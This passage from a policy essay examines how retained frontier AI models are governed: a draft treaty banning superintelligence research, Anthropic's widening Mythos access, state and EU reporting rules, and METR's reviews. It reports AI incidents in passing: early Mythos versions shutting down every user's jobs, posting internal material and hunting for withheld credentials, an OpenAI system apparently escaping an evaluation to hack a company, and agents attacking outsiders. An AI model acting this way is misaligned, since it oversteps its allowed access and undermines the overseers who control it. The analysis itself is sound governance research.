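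The European code of practice for general-purpose models similarly lets companies that sign it define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, within the limits of the Act. In California, a large developer can face a fine for breaking its own framework. The threat of a fine makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less in the next version.

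### A treaty that would ban the research itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a treaty to prevent such a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

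The draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the amount at which New York's law begins to apply. It would require approval only for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach 10^22. Any larger cluster would have to be in a monitored facility.

Even this draft would let companies keep the models they already have. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using these models, so they would ban only further training that uses more than 10^23 operations. They also judged that running the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement needs revisiting,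 because the 2026 attack on the HAWK signature scheme came from running a model that already existed. They warn that rules on training are not enough once running a model can do catastrophic harm.

The draft restricts research as well as training. Article VIII covers research on training methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or drastically cheaper to build, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips and ways of making them. A new international body would classify each restricted activity as controlled (monitored by officials) or prohibited. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

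Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general AI abilities. The technical body could also make exceptions to the training limits, including for runs above 10^24 FLOP, for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medicine.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, accompanied a 2025 book by MIRI's leaders. It was stricter about research but shared power more widely.

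| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted work on AI methods | Any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models; all AI research beyond machine learning | Only work that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Research on narrow applications | Not mentioned in the research article | "Permitted and encouraged" |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
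| Exceptions, such as safety evaluations | Two-thirds vote of a 15-member council | Technical body, unless the United States or China objects |

### How the draft would treat safety research

The small medical-advice model would need no permission under the November draft, because training it takes far less than 10^22 operations. Putting a hidden aim into a much larger model might take more than that, and then inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run. They could allow only techniques on an official list, which might hinder researchers who want to study how a new technique goes wrong. The company's plan to build a more capable successor would be illegal.

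These results are close to those Pistillo gets from the AI Act, but the treaty measures scale in numbers and relies much less on purpose. Article VIII restricts research based on what it would achieve, whatever the researcher intends. The earlier draft even presumed that anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. Under that presumption, a violator could not use the Soviet biologists' excuse that their secret work was defensive.

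But officials would have to predict what a line of research will lead to, much as American biologists must now predict whether an experiment could harm society. This is especially hard for safety research. OpenAI and others developed training on human feedback partly to make models do what people want, and it then helped turn language models into popular commercial products. Depending on how cautious they were, officials might have prohibited it or approved it as safety work.

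### Who would decide

The November draft gives the final say to an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. Each could veto the technical body's decisions, including its exceptions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms that the two countries might remain the council's only members. The reasoning is realistic, since no agreement would work without both countries and a small council can act quickly.

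It is also the arrangement's main weakness as a check on exemptions. If both countries wanted to train a very large model and call it a safety evaluation, no other member could stop them. With smallpox, governments that held no virus overruled the specialists who wanted to engineer it. The earlier treaty draft would have given other governments a similar chance, because ten of its 15 council seats were filled by election. But they could also have outvoted Washington or Beijing, which neither would be likely to accept.

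### Arguments over the research ban

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that without such restrictions a limit on computing power would become useless, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and could then escape approval. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own.

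This argument is sound if the trend continues, but it would require demanding inspections. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 research staff, and suggest interviews, checks on where people work and auditors inside high-risk organisations. These measures might catch a large project, but they concede that a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. Critics also worry that governments would abuse the power to track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence could concentrate power in perhaps one to ten people, which is persuasive only to readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive.

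Another objection to the treaty is that more capable AI could itself do the research needed to make AI safe. Anthropic is working towards this, and OpenAI once had a team for it. If the objection is right, the treaty would outlaw the most useful research tool. Scher and colleagues answer that weak models may be unable to solve the problem and that models strong enough to solve it may already be out of control. The two sides disagree about whether a model can be capable enough to help and still be safe to use. Neither can settle the question without building such models, which the treaty would prohibit.

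American courts might strike down the research ban. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a system under which the government would classify AI research as secret, as it does with nuclear weapons research. They conclude that this would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. Scher is also a lead author of the treaty draft. Signing a treaty would not make the ban constitutional, because the Constitution prevails over treaties in American law.

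Mark and Scher think the constitutional protection of speech probably covers algorithms but not model weights. Congress might therefore find it easier to limit who may hold or release a dangerous model than to stop people from publishing how to make one.

The draft also addresses what a withdrawing country may keep, which the mine treaty left open when Finland withdrew and kept its training mines. A country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and during that time the other members could ensure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. The earlier draft specifies that the country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. It could still keep copies of its models, but it would have few chips left to run them on.

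## Have AI developers and states stretched the research label?

AI developers have rarely needed a research exemption to keep a dangerous model, because hardly any law would require them to give the model up. This makes abuse difficult to prove, since a company can't exceed a permission it never needed. The fairest test is to compare how developers and governments use a model with the purpose they first stated. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the attack on HAWK. Access to Mythos and its successors has widened greatly since April 2026, and so has the range of permitted purposes. But Anthropic announced the main steps and had said from the start that it expected to expand access. There is much less public evidence about what other companies do internally, or what intelligence agencies do with the models they obtain.

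### From study to everyday work

Developers commonly use a model themselves before they sell it. Pistillo cites an OpenAI document showing that GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before its release in 2023. Anthropic wrote that it gave staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". It also wrote that it used Opus 4.7 substantially before release. OpenAI also mentions internal use of an unfinished version in its document on GPT-5.5.

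The delay in releasing GPT-4 has an innocent explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023) says that the company spent six months making the model safer, and that the model became 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests. Staff had to use the model to do this work. But this explains only the delay, and staff may also have used GPT-4 for ordinary work in the meantime.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a long report on the model's abilities and risks, is much more informative. The model looked so capable during training that Anthropic, for the first time, kept it out of its staff's coding tools for a 24-hour review. A small group ran about a dozen sets of tests. For example, they replayed a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents, and they tried to get the model to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. The group found no sign of hidden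 aims. Anthropic opened an early version to wide internal use on 24 February 2026 and announced the model publicly six weeks later.

The study-only period therefore lasted about a day. After that, Anthropic's staff used the model "extensively in the course of our day-to-day work", often with wider permissions and less supervision than they had given earlier models. They had it write a technical tutorial about AI chips, simplify in-house software and make code run faster. Some of this would probably count as product development under the EU's AI Act. But Anthropic had not promised to reserve the model for research, so these uses did not depart from a research purpose.

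Anthropic concedes that the review did not catch the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. It counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single test job, it shut down every user's similar jobs, despite a warning to be careful. Another version posted internal material on a public website. Several searched a computer's memory for login credentials that staff had withheld.

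This is a good argument for letting staff work with a new model, because testers struggle to simulate long sessions on real computers. But it also weakens any purpose test, because if ordinary work is the best way to discover how a model behaves, a company can truthfully describe almost all of its internal use as research.

Anthropic's scientists have also used a restricted model for work that most outside users could not yet do with it. In June Anthropic reported that its protein designers had used Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and had found strong candidates for nine of 14 target proteins. At the time, outsiders could use Mythos 5 only for cyber defence, though selected biologists were due to get access later. The work is scientific research by any normal definition, but it could also be worth a lot of money.

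There is less evidence about helpful-only models. The system card describes testers using a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to measure what it knew about biological and chemical weapons, but it doesn't describe staff using that version for everyday engineering. Kwon and Casper report that companies often use such models for research and development. This suggests that the practice exists, but it doesn't show that any company first restricted a model to red-teaming and then allowed other uses.

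### From a few users to many

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the first restricted release on 7 April. The release was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws in important software before other developers had equally capable models. Its terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. The table shows access to Mythos Preview and its successors from that release onward.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they received |
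|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and over 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | The general public | Fable 5, with filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry |
| 9 June | Existing Mythos Preview users | Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 without the cyber filters |
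| 21 August | Business customers of a code-scanning product | Scans that run on Mythos 5 |
| September | Vetted cybersecurity and life-science organisations | Mythos 5.1 |
| 6 October | Security teams that qualify for one of three access tiers | Several advanced models with fewer filters |
| 30 November | Verified US public-sector security teams | Mythos 5.2, on Amazon's cloud service for government |

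Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and it has kept to that. It also said it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Fable 5 was such a model. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request to it and pass risky ones to the weaker Opus 4.8.

The timing of that release invites suspicion. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. A week later, Anthropic called its safeguards "now robust enough for a general release".

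Both statements may have been honest. The first described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5's were deliberately imprecise. They blocked most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, and Anthropic admitted that they were stricter than it would like. Some evidence suggested that they worked. Outsiders offered rewards for jailbreaks searched for more than 1,000 hours and found none that worked on nearly all forbidden requests, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic itself decided how much resistance to jailbreaks was enough, and it stood to earn money from that decision.

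Rivals catching up is a weaker explanation for the June release, because Anthropic had just estimated that many other companies would need six to 12 months to build comparable models. It better explains the autumn changes, although the model that caught up was Anthropic's own. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a hacking test. The restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Once Anthropic's general-release models had reached that level, there was less reason to treat Mythos 5.1 as exceptional.

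The permitted purposes also grew. Partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the newer Mythos as designed to support the life sciences too. In June, Anthropic had planned to give biologists a version without the biology and chemistry filters. The cyber filters would stay on, so drug researchers would not also get hacking capabilities.

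Some of the later expansion was commercial. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Mythos 5 was available in the company's existing code-scanning service, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that business customers could use a public test version of the service. A scanner is presumably harder to misuse than direct access to the model, so this was a fairly cautious way to reach more people.

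It would be unfair to call all this function creep in Koops's sense, which requires imperceptible change, because Anthropic had written in April that it intended the work "to grow in scope". The way access carries over to new models deserves more suspicion. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview could move up to Mythos 5, and the October programme promises its members new models as they appear. An organisation that Anthropic vetted for one model may therefore receive a much more dangerous one on what looks like the same approval. AISI made a similar mistake in July, when it gave new models the internet access it had judged safe for older ones. Anthropic tests each new model and could tighten access, but it would have to decide to do so.

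### From a short period to an indefinite one

Project Glasswing has never had an end date, so Anthropic has not overrun one. Anthropic said at the start that the project would continue for many months and that defending the world's software might take years.

The project also has no test for when the work is finished. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that the difficulty was now verifying, reporting and repairing them. Partners began using the model to write repairs and check new software before release, even though one might have expected less need for a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws. Both uses are helpful and could continue for as long as people write software. Smallpox researchers have likewise found new reasons to keep the virus as they finished the original work.

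Internal use can also continue indefinitely. The known periods of internal use before release are short: six weeks for Mythos Preview and six months for GPT-4. But developers mostly disclose internal use when they announce a model, so outsiders would be least likely to hear about the models that are kept internal longest.

In June, Anthropic required all users of its Mythos-class models to let it store their requests and the model's answers for 30 days to look for misuse, and it promised to delete them afterwards in almost all cases. It has since made exceptions. Anthropic says some members of the October programme who already had an agreement that it would store nothing can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2 until a system that monitors data on the customer's own computers is ready.

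This is the clearest loosening of a safeguard in the Mythos record, and it favours some of the users who face the fewest filters. Security firms handle confidential material and might not have been able to use the model without the exception. But a temporary exception that depends on an unfinished product can last a long time, and Anthropic has given no end date.

### From defence to attack

Several governments have obtained models that the public can't use. Government bodies were among the outsiders who tested Mythos Preview before its announcement. The US government also had access to the model while it was restricted, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted versions of its hacking models to government partners, vetted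 researchers and companies. The November arrangement gives American public-sector teams access to Mythos 5.2 for cyber defence, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave the American government a regular way to see models early. Developers may voluntarily provide a model up to 30 days before their trusted partners receive it, and a classified benchmark of hacking ability determines which models the order covers. In a 2026 Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*, the researcher Burak Oktenli defends the arrangement as a way to identify dangerous capabilities without a licensing system. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that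 governments may have good reasons for access but objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria. It contrasts the order with the EU's AI Office, which can demand information and test models under published law.

A government can use early access to protect its own networks, warn software makers or plan attacks. The purpose test is especially weak here because defenders and attackers want much the same thing, a difficulty that biological threat assessment also raised. The tasks Anthropic proposed for its partners included penetration testing, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weak points. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known flaw in Windows. A defender could use that attack to check whether a repair works, and a spy could use it against anyone who had not installed the repair.

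There is no good public evidence that an agency obtained a model for defence or evaluation and then used it to attack. The nearest American examples are an unproven report and an open dispute. RUSI mentions claims that AI models supported the military operation to seize Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. If true, these claims concern military use of AI in general, not the misuse of a research permission. RUSI also describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over using models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In that dispute, the government argued openly for military uses and did not disguise them as research. It labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

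The best-documented state-backed attack did not depend on special access either. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and its own software to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. RUSI notes that this account comes from Anthropic. Intelligence agencies keep successful operations secret, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that states have not abused research exemptions. But the Chinese case does show that attackers can manage without one.

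Oktenli also mentions the OpenAI system that hacked another company in July, apparently after escaping from an internal evaluation. OpenAI had not changed the purpose of its research, so the case is evidence of poor containment rather than drift.

Little is publicly known about what evaluators tell intelligence agencies, but in Britain the two do work together. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design of AISI's hardest hacking test. RUSI adds that the American testing body now has a mandate centred on national security, and that some private evaluators have moved closer to security agencies. An evaluator who finds that a model can break into widely used software ought to tell the people who defend the country's networks. But GCHQ also spies on foreign networks, and outsiders can't check which part of the agency uses such a warning.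 None of this shows that AISI has passed on methods of attack.

The American government has also restricted access when it saw a threat. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that adversaries might exploit a jailbreak. Anthropic shut off access for everyone and later, with the government's approval, restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. RUSI warns that such cut-offs encourage other countries to build their own models.

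### Why drift is likely without bad faith

The most obvious pressure is financial. Stix and colleagues argue that a company gains most from its best model by using it to automate the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. That would help the company build its next model sooner and pull further ahead of its rivals. They think companies may release less as a result.

Anthropic's tests help explain why a developer might be tempted to use a model reserved for safety research in its other work. In one test, models had to speed up a program that trains language models. Mythos Preview achieved an average speed-up of about 52 times, compared with 34 times for Opus 4.6. Anthropic estimates that a person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of four times. It still judged that Mythos Preview was far from replacing its researchers and would not double the pace of AI progress,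 though it was less sure of this than for any earlier model. Even so, a manager would have trouble justifying a rule that only the safety team may use such a tool when other engineers could benefit from it.

Outside access also has commercial value. Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The credits helped defenders who might not have paid, and also led large companies to rely on the product. RUSI suggests that the commercial benefits of being the government's trusted partner may outweigh the trouble.

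The cost of training adds to the pressure. By the time a company learns that a model is too dangerous to sell, it has already paid for the training. Executives who have just withheld an expensive product want something to show for it, even though economists would say that money already spent should not affect the decision. The only uses left are internal work and access for selected partners. Each further use costs only computing time, which is a sound reason to use the model and makes the pressure harder to resist.

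Good performance can also weaken supervision without anyone deciding to abandon a precaution, as each person checks a little less often over time. Anthropic observes that people have a natural incentive to watch more capable models less closely, because the models usually succeed and are most useful when left alone. This happened with Mythos Preview, which staff gave more freedom because it was more reliable than its predecessors. Its rare failures were then more serious.

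Secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing any of this. Companies have competitive reasons to hide what their best models can do and how much they rely on them. Stix and colleagues found so little public information about internal use that they treated the gap itself as a problem. Anthropic's system card, the company's first for a model it was not putting on general sale, is a partial exception, and most of the incidents described here come from it. A company that had used a similar model in the same way but published nothing would have a much cleaner public record.

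## Which reporting rules hold anyone back?

Mandatory reporting can remove the advantage a company gains by publishing nothing. California has required reports on internally used models since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice. None of these rules would give the public a list of the dangerous models a company keeps.

### California's confidential summaries

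California's law applies to stored models as well as released ones. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risks from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose.

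The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. Those officials don't get the test results behind the summaries, and Kwon and Casper found that the law doesn't provide for independent verification.

Legislators had considered a stricter law. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that took internal risk assessments out of the public disclosure rules and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another Assembly analysis describes a draft that required yearly outside audits from 2030. The final law requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

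Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company that lost a helpful-only model to thieves would not have to report it until somebody got hurt. A model's deception can count without any injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe by doing so. Most of what Anthropic disclosed about Mythos Preview, such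 as the model shutting down other users' jobs, would probably not qualify.

From 2027 the office will publish anonymised information about incidents each year, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Someone must first notice that a report is missing or false. An employee might notice, and the law protects some employees who report serious dangers. Contractors lost this protection, according to the Assembly's list of amendments.

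The threat of fines for breaking a published safety framework may already have led one developer to promise less. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic had written a separate "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. The law still requires a framework to describe how the company manages internal risks, but it is hard for a company to breach a description that contains no commitments.

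### New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act requires similar quarterly summaries but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also register with the state, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and publish yearly reports. When the governor signed the act, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Kwon and Casper found no independent verification here either, and no whistleblower protections.

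The register is already open, but the reporting duties have not started, so there is no record of compliance yet. A shorter deadline helps officials only once somebody has noticed the incident. AISI's staff, for example, took three days to discover that their agents were attacking outsiders. The state rules may also be short-lived. Mowshowitz writes that a leaked draft bill, which Anthropic had shared with Congress, would override significant parts of state law.

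In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice send the Commission's AI Office a detailed Model Report on a model's risks and safeguards when they place the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the main document is a general safety framework, according to Kwon and Casper. A company may therefore never write the most informative report for a model it keeps to itself, unless the AI Office accepts Pistillo's argument that building a model into an internal system can count as placing it on the market.

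The code is better on incidents, which signatories must report throughout a model's life. The deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Signatories must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody is hurt. The AI Office could therefore learn of a theft that a company does not have to report in California.

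Signatories publish summaries of their reports only when needed to assess or reduce the risks, but the AI Office can demand more information and test models itself. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

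### What Anthropic disclosed anyway

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the most revealing public document about a retained model, and it discloses more than any of these laws require. The report, published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. One of them, Model 2, was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. Under California's law, Anthropic did not have to tell the public about Model 2 because it had not released the model.

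The same report disclosed a long failure of the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. California's definition of an incident would not cover this unless someone got hurt. Legislators had also dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses another disclosure, about unrestricted agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

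Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this. But the filters were off for 11 months, and the public learned about it four months after the problem ended. Anthropic also decided what to leave out of the public version.

### METR reads the private version

METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable AI models, compared parts of Anthropic's case with evidence the public could not see. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

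METR's best guess was that the risk in July had been low, as Anthropic had said. But it based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

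This gives limited reassurance about keeping a model. The argument that a model is safe to keep because it can't do much harm fails for a sufficiently capable successor, and Anthropic was already using a somewhat more capable model.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August and October METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets that threshold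 itself, and its August report lists an update to the threshold among recent policy changes.

The public and private versions also differed on the speed-up. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the text METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but readers would have learned more from "roughly two".

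Readers can't check most of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a commercial reason, but arguably also a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast.

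METR's reviews have probably had some effect on what Anthropic writes. METR (2026) reviewed the February version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, then received a revised version on 3 March and expected the public text to follow it. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. These corrections to documents were useful, but there is no public evidence that a METR review has made Anthropic stop using a model or restrict access to one.

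Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

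METR's published criticism is some evidence that it can disagree with Anthropic despite these ties. Its dependence on Anthropic more clearly affects what it may see and publish. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even a fully independent auditor would have no agreed standard to apply, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence published so that other researchers can examine it.

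Outside review can cover several companies. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risks from AI agents they use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. All four had volunteered, so the pilot doesn't show what would happen if a company refused.

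### AI reporting beside the older regimes

| Regime | What the holder reports | How often | What the public sees | Who checks | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Mines kept, used and planned for use | Yearly | The reports | No routine inspectors | None |
| Biological defence | Programmes and facilities, but no amounts | Yearly | About a third of declarations | Nobody | None |
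| Nerve agents and other Schedule 1 chemicals | Amounts made, used and stored; next year's plans | Yearly | Very little | International inspectors | Possible loss of voting rights (Syria, 2021) |
| Smallpox virus | Each proposed project and its results | Per project, then yearly | The committee's reasons | WHO committee and inspectors | No permission for the work |
| US-funded pathogen research | The scientist's own classification of the project | Before each grant application | A yearly summary of reviews | Institution and agency; optional audits | Loss of funding |
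| California, SB 53 | Summaries of internal risk; incidents | Usually quarterly; within 15 days | Anonymised yearly incident data from 2027 | Nobody independent | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Summaries of internal risk; incidents; registration | Quarterly; within 72 hours | Yearly reports by a state office | Nobody independent | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code of practice | Model Report; safety framework; incidents | On release and after major changes; within 2 to 15 days | Summaries, where needed | AI Office may test models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

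Publicity alone has a mixed record. Some governments gave up thousands of surplus landmines after years of public reports, but Bangladesh has declared the same unused stock year after year. Japan submitted its whaling plans for scientific review as required and kept whaling until a court ruled against it. Secret declarations that nobody checks have done worse. The Soviet Union, for example, filed declarations about its biological activities while making biological weapons.

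Holders of dangerous capabilities and research permits have changed their behaviour more reliably when an outsider could refuse them permission. Governments stopped the genetic engineering of smallpox, and the International Court of Justice ordered Japan to revoke its whaling permits. American researchers altered three bird-flu and similar projects to get them through review. Nerve-agent inspectors have less power to refuse, but they can compare a laboratory's forecast with what it actually made, and no diversion from a regularly inspected research site is publicly known. Nobody outside an AI company has comparable power over a model the company keeps for itself, except perhaps the EU's AI Office where the AI Act applies.

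Embarrassment can also hold companies back. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, after a run of incidents with misaligned models in 2026. Those incidents had affected outsiders and made the news, which probably put more pressure on the companies than a confidential quarterly summary would.

A handful of cases can't prove that any of these features caused the change. The chemical treaty combines inspectors with a numerical cap, forecasts and sanctions, so nobody can tell how much each contributes. Governments choose which treaties to join, and those that readily admit inspectors may be the ones with least to hide. Other pressures may also have contributed, since old mines are expensive to store and Japanese demand for whale meat was already falling. The chemical record would look just as clean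 if cheating had gone undetected. New York's shorter deadline won't settle much either, because the largest developers will have to comply with both states' laws.

### A declaration for one retained model

Under the laws, developers report on risk in general. A reader needs a few facts about each dangerous model, stated the same way every year, to spot when a model is being used for a new purpose or kept without being used. Suppose a company made a helpful-only model in February 2026 to test the filters on its products, and a stronger one in September. Its first yearly declaration might look like this.

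| Field | Public declaration | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding ways past the filters on released products; unchanged since February | Which products and filters |
| Versions held | Two: the February model, unused since July, and the September model | Number of copies, storage sites, file fingerprints |
| People with access | 34, up from 12 in February: 15 red-teamers and 19 other engineers | Names, roles and login records |
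| Uses made | 9,000 chip-hours: 60% red-teaming, 20% training filters, 20% writing code. Planned for 2027: 6,000, all red-teaming | Log of each project |
| Results | 41 weaknesses found, 38 repaired | How to exploit each weakness |
| Substitutes considered | A free open-weight model found 30 of the 41 | Test settings and full results |
| Next review | 1 June 2027, by an outside reviewer; the company deletes the February model unless the reviewer agrees to keep it | The reviewer's full comments |

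A critic could raise several objections from the public column. The stated purpose has not changed, but access has nearly tripled and 1,800 chip-hours went to writing code, which is unrelated to testing filters. The February model is idle. The substitute found almost three quarters of the weaknesses, so the case for keeping the September model depends on how serious the 11 it missed were. Next year's declaration would show whether the company kept to its plan.

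Some details would be dangerous to publish. Instructions for exploiting the three unrepaired weaknesses and the company's method for removing the model's refusals would help attackers immediately. Knowing the storage sites and security arrangements would help thieves. A foreign intelligence service would know whom to bribe or threaten if it had a list of the 34 people. If the model were good at biology, a poisoner could learn from detailed test results which methods worked.

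Companies will be tempted to put too much in the annex to protect commercial secrets. California's law lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The same rule would suit the annex. A company worried about rivals could round its chip-hours to the nearest thousand without hiding the share used for coding.

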